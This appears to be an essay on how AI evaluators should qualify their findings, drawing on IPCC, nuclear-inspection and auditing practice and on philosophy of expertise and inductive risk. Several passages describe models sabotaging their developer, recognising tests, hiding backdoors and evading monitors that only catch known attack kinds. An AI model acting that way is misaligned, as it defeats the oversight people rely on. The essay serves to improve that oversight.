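Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its scientists can tell governments how much warming to expect from a given amount of emissions, but governments choose the target. Governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and scientists can object if a change contradicts the underlying report. In 2014 governments removed figures from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the material stayed in the full report. The approval process therefore protected the full report better than the summary, which is the part most politicians read.

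AI now has two scientific panels. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The report covers capabilities, risks and ways of managing them, and makes no policy recommendations. It describes disagreements among experts but has no probability scale like the IPCC's. More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, published in February 2026, which the United States declined to back. They found that testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

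The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must produce a summary report for a UN dialogue, whose first session was set for Geneva in July 2026. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a principle the IPCC states in almost the same words. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so if a report doesn't mention autonomous weapons, governments can't conclude that the panel found nothing worrying about them.

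Neither AI panel has its own inspectors or the power to demand a company's logs, so a weakness that nobody has published will be missing from their reports too.

### Which rules carry over to AI

The UK AI Security Institute already limits its claims. In a 2024 document on its approach to evaluations, it wrote that testing advanced AI was a young science with almost no established best practice. Its evaluations were therefore not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, it said, and it didn't aim to designate any system as "safe". It had already stated in its founding document that it wouldn't be responsible for decisions to release a model. When it tested OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart in late 2024, the two institutes warned that their time and resources were limited and that more of both could have widened their findings.

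These are sensible limits, but the general disclaimer is the same whether the institute has spent three days with a model or three months, so a reader learns nothing from it about a particular test. The IAEA's wording is more useful because it changes with the access its inspectors have.

The distinction nuclear inspectors draw between "declared" and "all" material would work well for AI. An evaluator who tests every model on a company's list could report a result for the declared models. These could include unreleased models the company has described, such as Anthropic's Model 2. To report on all the company's models, the evaluator would need more than the company's word. It would also need the right to search for unlisted models, for example by checking the company's chips against a register of jobs.

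Evaluators could adopt the auditors' headings too. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could qualify their account "except for the possible effects" of the roughly 10% of agent activity missing from their transcripts. They would give no opinion on OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside their scope. The investigators disclosed both limits, but a standard heading would show them to people who read only the first page. If OpenAI refused Apollo Research evidence partway through an assessment, Apollo could do as an auditor would and ask OpenAI to reconsider, then tell OpenAI's board, and finally change the heading.

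Under the auditing standard, an auditor must disclaim an opinion when it has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but can't work out their combined effect. This is meant to happen only in "extremely rare circumstances", but it may turn out to be common in AI. METR had a similar problem at Anthropic in October 2026, when it had plenty of data on how much AI was speeding up research but no settled way to combine it.

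The IPCC's two scales would have made METR's review of the August risk report easier to summarise. "Low risk, low confidence" is short enough for a headline and, unlike "low risk, high confidence", means that a government should pay for better evidence before relying on the conclusion.

Companies fear that an assessor's report will be used in court. A law modeled on accident investigation could keep the assessor's analysis out of lawsuits for damages while leaving the underlying logs available to victims. Evaluators can't create this protection by contract, and lawmakers should probably grant it only to investigators who can demand records, as the NTSB can. Otherwise a company could choose a friendly investigator, disclose very little and still get legal protection.

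Evaluators will find the election observers' refusal harder to copy as long as companies can turn to a less demanding evaluator. If evaluators agreed on fixed wording for partial access, a limited assessment would be harder to pass off as a full one, so they would have less need to refuse.

### What AI lacks

Nuclear inspectors have an agreed quantity to count. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 30 and ships 50, inspectors should find 80. If they find 78, two kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kilograms of uranium in Iran would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

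The IAEA can therefore say how serious the gap in its knowledge is, even though it doesn't know where the uranium went. Nobody can do the same for the 10% of agent activity missing from the Hugging Face transcripts, which could be trivial or could include the worst thing the agents did. Counting copies of a model doesn't reveal theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place and the count stays the same. Inspectors can count chips, but there is no fixed amount of computing at which a model becomes dangerous.

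Auditors also have an agreed standard, so they can define an error as a difference between what a company reported and what accounting rules require. No comparable rules limit how often a model may deceive its users or how much sabotage a monitor may miss. An auditor can usefully check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but a company with a lax framework could pass easily. The auditor should state that the opinion covers only compliance with the framework, so that nobody mistakes it for a judgement that the framework is good enough.

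Annual conclusions are less useful for AI than for uranium because AI develops so quickly. The IAEA's board discussed the agency's report on 2025 in June 2026, when evidence from the middle of 2025 was almost a year old. At the doubling rate METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about sixfold in that time. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had this problem. OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model after the authors had finished writing, and Bengio had to add a note about them. Later that year the team began publishing shorter updates between editions.

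More frequent reports help, but evaluators also need to know when an old finding has stopped applying. IAEA inspectors seal a container so that they don't have to measure its contents again at every visit. An AI evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint it tested, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different code. A regulator could later compare the published code with the one for the model the company was running, and a match would show that the weights were the same. The company could still have given the model new tools, wider permissions or a weaker monitor, so the evaluator would also have to record the model's tools, permissions and monitoring.

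## Which questions an observer can settle and which it cannot

Rules about wording only help an evaluator who knows which claims it can vouch for. After testing a new model, an evaluator might write "we found no significant risk that this model would sabotage its developer". This one sentence contains five claims, and the evaluator has much better grounds for some than for others.

### Five claims in one sentence

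| Claim | Where it comes in | The evaluator's position |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in the tests | "we found" | Authority, because it ran the tests and has the logs |
| What the model tends to do | "this model would" | Expert opinion, which others with the same data may dispute |
| What the model will do in future use | "would sabotage its developer" | One voice among several, since the developer decides how to use the model |
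| How much risk counts as significant | "significant" | It can state a threshold but can't settle the right one |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Unstated, but most readers will infer it | No more authority than anyone else, unless it has a mandate to decide |

"We found no risk" can mean that the evaluator looked for a risk and didn't find one, or that it established that there is none. The logs can show that the evaluator looked and found nothing, but many readers will assume that no risk exists.

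Suppose the evaluator gave the model 300 independent chances to sabotage an experiment, and the model took none of them. The evaluator can vouch for that result, and zero cases in 300 trials puts the upper bound on the sabotage rate at about 1%. The claim that this bound also holds in real use is an expert opinion, because it assumes that the model would behave the same way if it didn't suspect a test.

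The forecast depends on how many real chances for sabotage the model will have, which the evaluator may not know. The tests can't rule out a sabotage rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a model with 1,000 chances a month would sabotage something about once a month, while a model with ten would do so about once in eight years. The developer knows best how many chances it plans to give the model, and it can change its plans.

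Whether one act of sabotage a month is "significant" depends on the damage. A spoiled experiment might delay work by a few days, but nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. The evaluator can explain where it set the threshold, but its knowledge of AI doesn't entitle it to decide what risks other people should accept.

### How a non-expert can judge an expert

Most readers can't check even the first two claims for themselves. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

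Laypeople find the arguments hard to use because they can't judge most of the premises. They may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, but a weak one, because a quick, polished speaker may just be well coached.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded the most promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove dishonesty. But knowing who paid for a study still helps a reader judge how far to trust it.

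Agreement among experts can mislead. Suppose a reader thinks a developer's monitoring has a 50% chance of working. If an evaluator who is right 80% of the time reports that it works, the reader should raise that estimate to 80%. How much a second favourable report should add depends on how the second evaluator reached that conclusion.

| What the second evaluator does | Chance that the monitoring works |
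|---|---|
| Runs its own tests, with the same accuracy and independent errors | 94% |
| Reviews the first report, and would endorse it 90% of the time if it were right and 60% if it were wrong | 86% |
| Repeats the first report without checking | 80% |

Goldman's principle is that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert was just as likely to agree when the first was wrong as when the first was right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle doesn't hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. This dispute doesn't affect the last row, where the second evaluator would repeat the report whether it was right or wrong. In practice, many evaluators will fall somewhere between the first row and the last. For example, OpenAI's four assessors run different tests, but all of them depend on material from OpenAI,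 so anything it left out could mislead all four.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. Some claims about AI development become checkable in the same way. Epoch AI can compare its estimate of a data centre's power with a permit that turns up later, but observers may never have such a check for a claim about a model's disposition.

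### Deference or advice

Once readers have found a reliable expert, they have to decide whether to stop relying on their own reasoning. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz discusses the political version of this question, which is how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers, roughly, that someone can have authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by deciding for yourself what to do.

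Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explains that when an authority believes something, that fact replaces your other reasons for or against believing it, instead of adding to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. You still remember the other reasons, but you stop weighing them. In her book *Epistemic Authority*, she adds that if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had the same kind of reason to believe that.

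The main argument for pre-emption is that it makes a reader right more often. Suppose an evaluator gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a reader gets 70, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the evaluator will be right on 27 of those. A reader who always defers to the evaluator will get 90 right, while one who sides with the evaluator in a random half of the disagreements will get about 80.

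Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that you could follow an expert every time without setting your own reasons aside, by treating the expert's word as evidence strong enough to outweigh them. She also thinks some policies are better than always deferring, such as deferring except when you know the expert is wrong. Under that policy, the score rises to 93 if the reader in the example can recognise three of the evaluator's ten mistakes. To spot a mistake, such as the evaluator testing a different checkpoint from the one the developer released, the reader has to keep using their own information.

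Pre-emption also gives no guidance when authorities disagree. METR and Anthropic disagreed in 2026 about whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough, so a reader who deferred completely to both would have had to believe contradictory things. Lackey also warns that people who stop looking at other evidence have little to fall back on if their authority turns out to be unreliable.

She therefore wants people to treat experts as advisers, as a jury does when it weighs expert testimony. A good adviser explains the reasons for a view and can answer questions about it. This seems the better model for AI evaluators. It matters little for the record of the tests, since most readers have no evidence of their own about what happened in the lab. It matters much more for the forecast, because the developer, its staff and outside security experts may each know something the evaluator doesn't.

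Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, separately objects to Raz that being a good guide is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over someone. A financial adviser might manage your savings better than you do, but that doesn't give them a right to move your money. Similarly, an evaluator that judged risks better than parliament would still need a mandate before it could decide which risks the public must accept.

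### How much evidence is enough

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists can't leave every value judgement to other people, and the argument would apply to evaluators too. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves an ethical judgement. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

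Suppose an evaluator has run 300 tests without seeing sabotage, and has decided that a sabotage rate of 1% or more is significant. It still has to choose what chance it will accept of clearing a model whose rate is exactly 1%.

| Tolerated chance of wrongly clearing that model | Clean tests needed | What the evaluator can report after 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 161 | No significant risk |
| 5% | 299 | No significant risk |
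| 1% | 459 | Not enough evidence |
| 0.1% | 688 | Not enough evidence |

The model behaved identically in all four rows. An evaluator worried about spoiled experiments might accept 5%, while one worried about stolen weights might insist on 0.1%. A stricter standard also has drawbacks, because it takes more tests and can delay a harmless model. Many fields use 5% by habit, but the usual levels have no rigid theoretical justification, according to a statistics textbook Rudner quotes.

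Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, revived the argument in 2000 with the example of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. As *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) summarises her case, if scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, regulators will shut down useful economic activity, and if they wrongly clear them, the public will remain exposed. Douglas finds that scientists choose which error to risk throughout a study, for example when they interpret ambiguous data. An AI evaluator faces the same choice when reading transcripts. If three of the 300 are ambiguous, an evaluator who reads them as innocent will report a sabotage rate of zero, and one who reads them as sabotage will report 1%.

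In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. He argued that how serious a mistake is depends on how people use the hypothesis, and the scientist can't know all the uses. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children.

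His approach would suit a finding with many readers. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 4%. The regulator in the earlier release example, whose limit was 5%, should allow the release. Another regulator, who thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a delay, should set the limit at 1% and delay. Both can use the same figure, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose between their limits.

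Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, which takes the same kind of decision. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Someone who would bet at four to one that the ice on a lake will hold doesn't need a theory about their own confidence. This answer works better for private beliefs than for published ones, because an evaluator has to decide when to stop testing and whether to print "4%" or "between 1% and 15%". In *Individual values and inductive risk*, Hatchwell has since renewed the defence of Jeffrey by appealing to theories of rational belief.

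Evaluators often can't justify any single probability, but Gregor Betz points out that they can give a range, describe something as merely possible, or make the finding conditional, as in "if a 5% chance of error is acceptable, then…". These claims are weaker, so scientists may be able to establish them beyond reasonable doubt without relying on moral or political values.

Douglas answers this by arguing that a statement of uncertainty is itself uncertain, and that deciding to ignore the remaining uncertainty "is always a moral judgment". She seems to be right in principle, since someone still has to decide which doubts are reasonable and which range to print. But hedging can make the value judgement much smaller in practice. An evaluator that publishes the whole table of tolerated errors, for example, leaves the most important choice to its readers.

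The two sides also make similar recommendations. Betz notes that Douglas herself favours making findings conditional on stated value assumptions. According to Brown, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, most specialists reject the ideal of value-free science.

The evaluator in the example could replace its original sentence with something like this:

> In November 2026 we gave one checkpoint of this model 300 opportunities to sabotage an experiment, and it took none. A model that took 1% of such opportunities on average would have about a 5% chance of the same result. We don't know how often the model recognised the test, and we have not judged what level of risk is acceptable.

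This is longer and less quotable, but the evaluator can defend every part of it.

### Explanations that come from the developer

After an incident, the developer may be the only one with the logs that would show what caused it. Lackey gives a relevant example. An oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a brief conversation with a competent colleague who read the scans. The diagnosis is correct, and she may even know that it is, but she hasn't seen the results and can't answer the patient's questions. Lackey calls this isolated second-hand knowledge and argues that it isn't enough for an expert to make a flat assertion.

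If a developer blames an incident on a faulty network setting and an evaluator repeats this without seeing the setting, the evaluator is in the oncologist's position. Like the evaluator in the last row of the table on agreement, it has added no evidence to the developer's account, but its name on the report may make readers more confident in the claim.

If an evaluator has only the developer's word that a faulty setting let an agent get onto the internet, it would do better to write "the developer told us that…". If the evaluator saw the setting, or recreated the fault and watched an agent get onto the internet, it could say more on its own authority. Even then, it would have shown only that the fault could have caused the incident. The evaluator would need the original logs to show that it did.

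### Systems more capable than their examiners

Rost argues that examiners need to be about as capable as an AI system to verify its capabilities, whereas a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without matching the plant's capabilities. Examiners can meet this requirement for the sentencing software he discusses, which predicts reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers do. The requirement gets harder to meet as systems improve.

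Checking work is often easier than doing it, so an observer can settle some questions about work it could not have done itself. A computer can check every step of a proof that its user could never have found. Evaluators can likewise confirm that an agent stayed within its permissions, even if they don't understand how it did the work.

Rost's argument is more convincing when the result doesn't reveal whether something is wrong. A well-hidden backdoor, for example, looks like ordinary code. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts of the kinds people can think of and 5% of attempts of other kinds. If a very capable model splits its attempts evenly between the two, the monitor will catch half of them. But the evaluator would report 95%, because it can only stage attacks of the kinds people have thought of.

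Goldman's advice about arguments also fails here, because a system that out-argued its examiners might be right or might just be better at arguing. Evaluators of such a system should put more weight on facts they can establish without understanding or trusting it, such as which networks it could reach and which files it could change.

### Questions of law

Courts have the final say on whether a developer broke the law, but they often need an observer's help with the facts. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer's duty to report a model's deception depends partly on whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An evaluator with the logs can speak with authority about what the model did and give an expert opinion on how much the risk rose, but whether the rise was "material" is a legal question. A regulator such as the EU AI Office can interpret the law when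 it enforces a rule, but the EU's courts can overrule it.

Courts also decide which experts to listen to. Goldman writes that from 1923 to 1993 American courts asked whether an expert's method was generally accepted in its field, and that the Supreme Court has since recommended that judges consider several criteria, including general acceptance and peer review. Methods for measuring whether a model is disposed to sabotage are still unsettled, so a developer's lawyers would have good grounds to challenge testimony that relies on them.

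### Whether a system has experiences

An evaluator can report the statements a model makes about its own feelings, how consistent they are, and whether the developer trained the model to make them. None of this settles whether the model feels anything. If a developer trains a model to deny or claim feelings, it will do so whether or not it has any, so its statements are not evidence either way.

In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) object to the way companies and regulators treat users who feel a connection with an AI system as simply mistaken. They take no position on the inner lives of AI systems. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, affecting an estimated 800,000 users, many people complained. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that critics took the complaints as a sign of unhealthy dependency and didn't listen to what the users said they had lost. In their view,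 anyone who wants to override people's accounts of their own experience must state adequate grounds and stay open to correction.

Bye and Kuhlmann are right that users know best what a conversation meant to them, but neither users nor evaluators are authorities on whether the system felt anything. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that AI companions can do serious harm, and they distinguish warning people about a product from correcting their perceptions. An observer can base such warnings on ordinary evidence, such as whether heavy users lose sleep or money.

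Whether a system has interests that people ought to respect is partly a moral question, so even a complete theory of consciousness might not answer it. People could make the mistake of mistreating a system that can suffer, or of giving up useful technology to protect one that can't. An observer that declared a system to have no experiences would be choosing to risk the first mistake, without the evidence or the mandate to make that choice.

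### Replies, dissents and corrections

An evaluator can give people better reasons to accept its expert opinions by publishing its methods, so that readers can check its reasoning. Rost does this well with his own judgements of six ways of governing AI. He links each of his 36 ratings to its evidence, so a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest. He also marks the borderline ratings and describes what findings would count against his conclusions.

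Replication is stronger evidence, provided the second team designs its own tests. Running the same code on the same transcripts would catch calculation errors but repeat any mistake in the design.

A right of reply helps because the developer may know that the evaluator has misread a log. GAO, the US government's auditor, usually lets an agency comment on a draft and prints the comments with the final report. An AI evaluator could give a developer two weeks to reply, print the reply, and mark which points it was able to check. The evaluator should publish even if the reply is late, so that the developer can't delay a finding it dislikes.

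Teams should also publish their disagreements. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, insisted on adding his own appendix to its report. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster. A report that gave only an agreed middle figure would have left out the most useful information, that the engineers, who were closest to the hardware, were far more worried than their managers.

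Each correction needs a date, a reason and a link to the old version. If an evaluator quietly edits its reports, readers can't judge its track record. An evaluator that lists no corrections may never have rechecked its work, even though a long list may look worse.

### The case against too much caution

Developers don't have to follow these rules. If a chief executive calls a model safe and the evaluator responds with four qualifications, journalists and politicians may quote only the chief executive. Betz mentions a similar objection to value-free advice in general, that policymakers may ignore advice that is too nuanced or make worse decisions because of it. He says the philosophers who raise this objection give no detailed evidence for it, but he thinks it deserves investigation.

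The objection is strong against evaluators who keep quiet until they are nearly certain. Suppose an evaluator has 100 possible warnings, each with an 80% chance of being right. If it publishes none of them, it avoids about 20 false alarms but withholds about 80 correct warnings. It should publish them all and state the 80% probability with each one, so that governments can at least start on precautions that take little money or effort.

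The objection is weaker against evaluators who are careful about how much they claim, because they can still be blunt. Showing that an argument is bad usually takes much less evidence than showing that a model is dangerous. METR, for instance, could fault Anthropic's evidence after reading only the company's own report. An evaluator that has read a company's evidence is well placed to say "The company hasn't shown that its model is safe," which is short enough for a headline.
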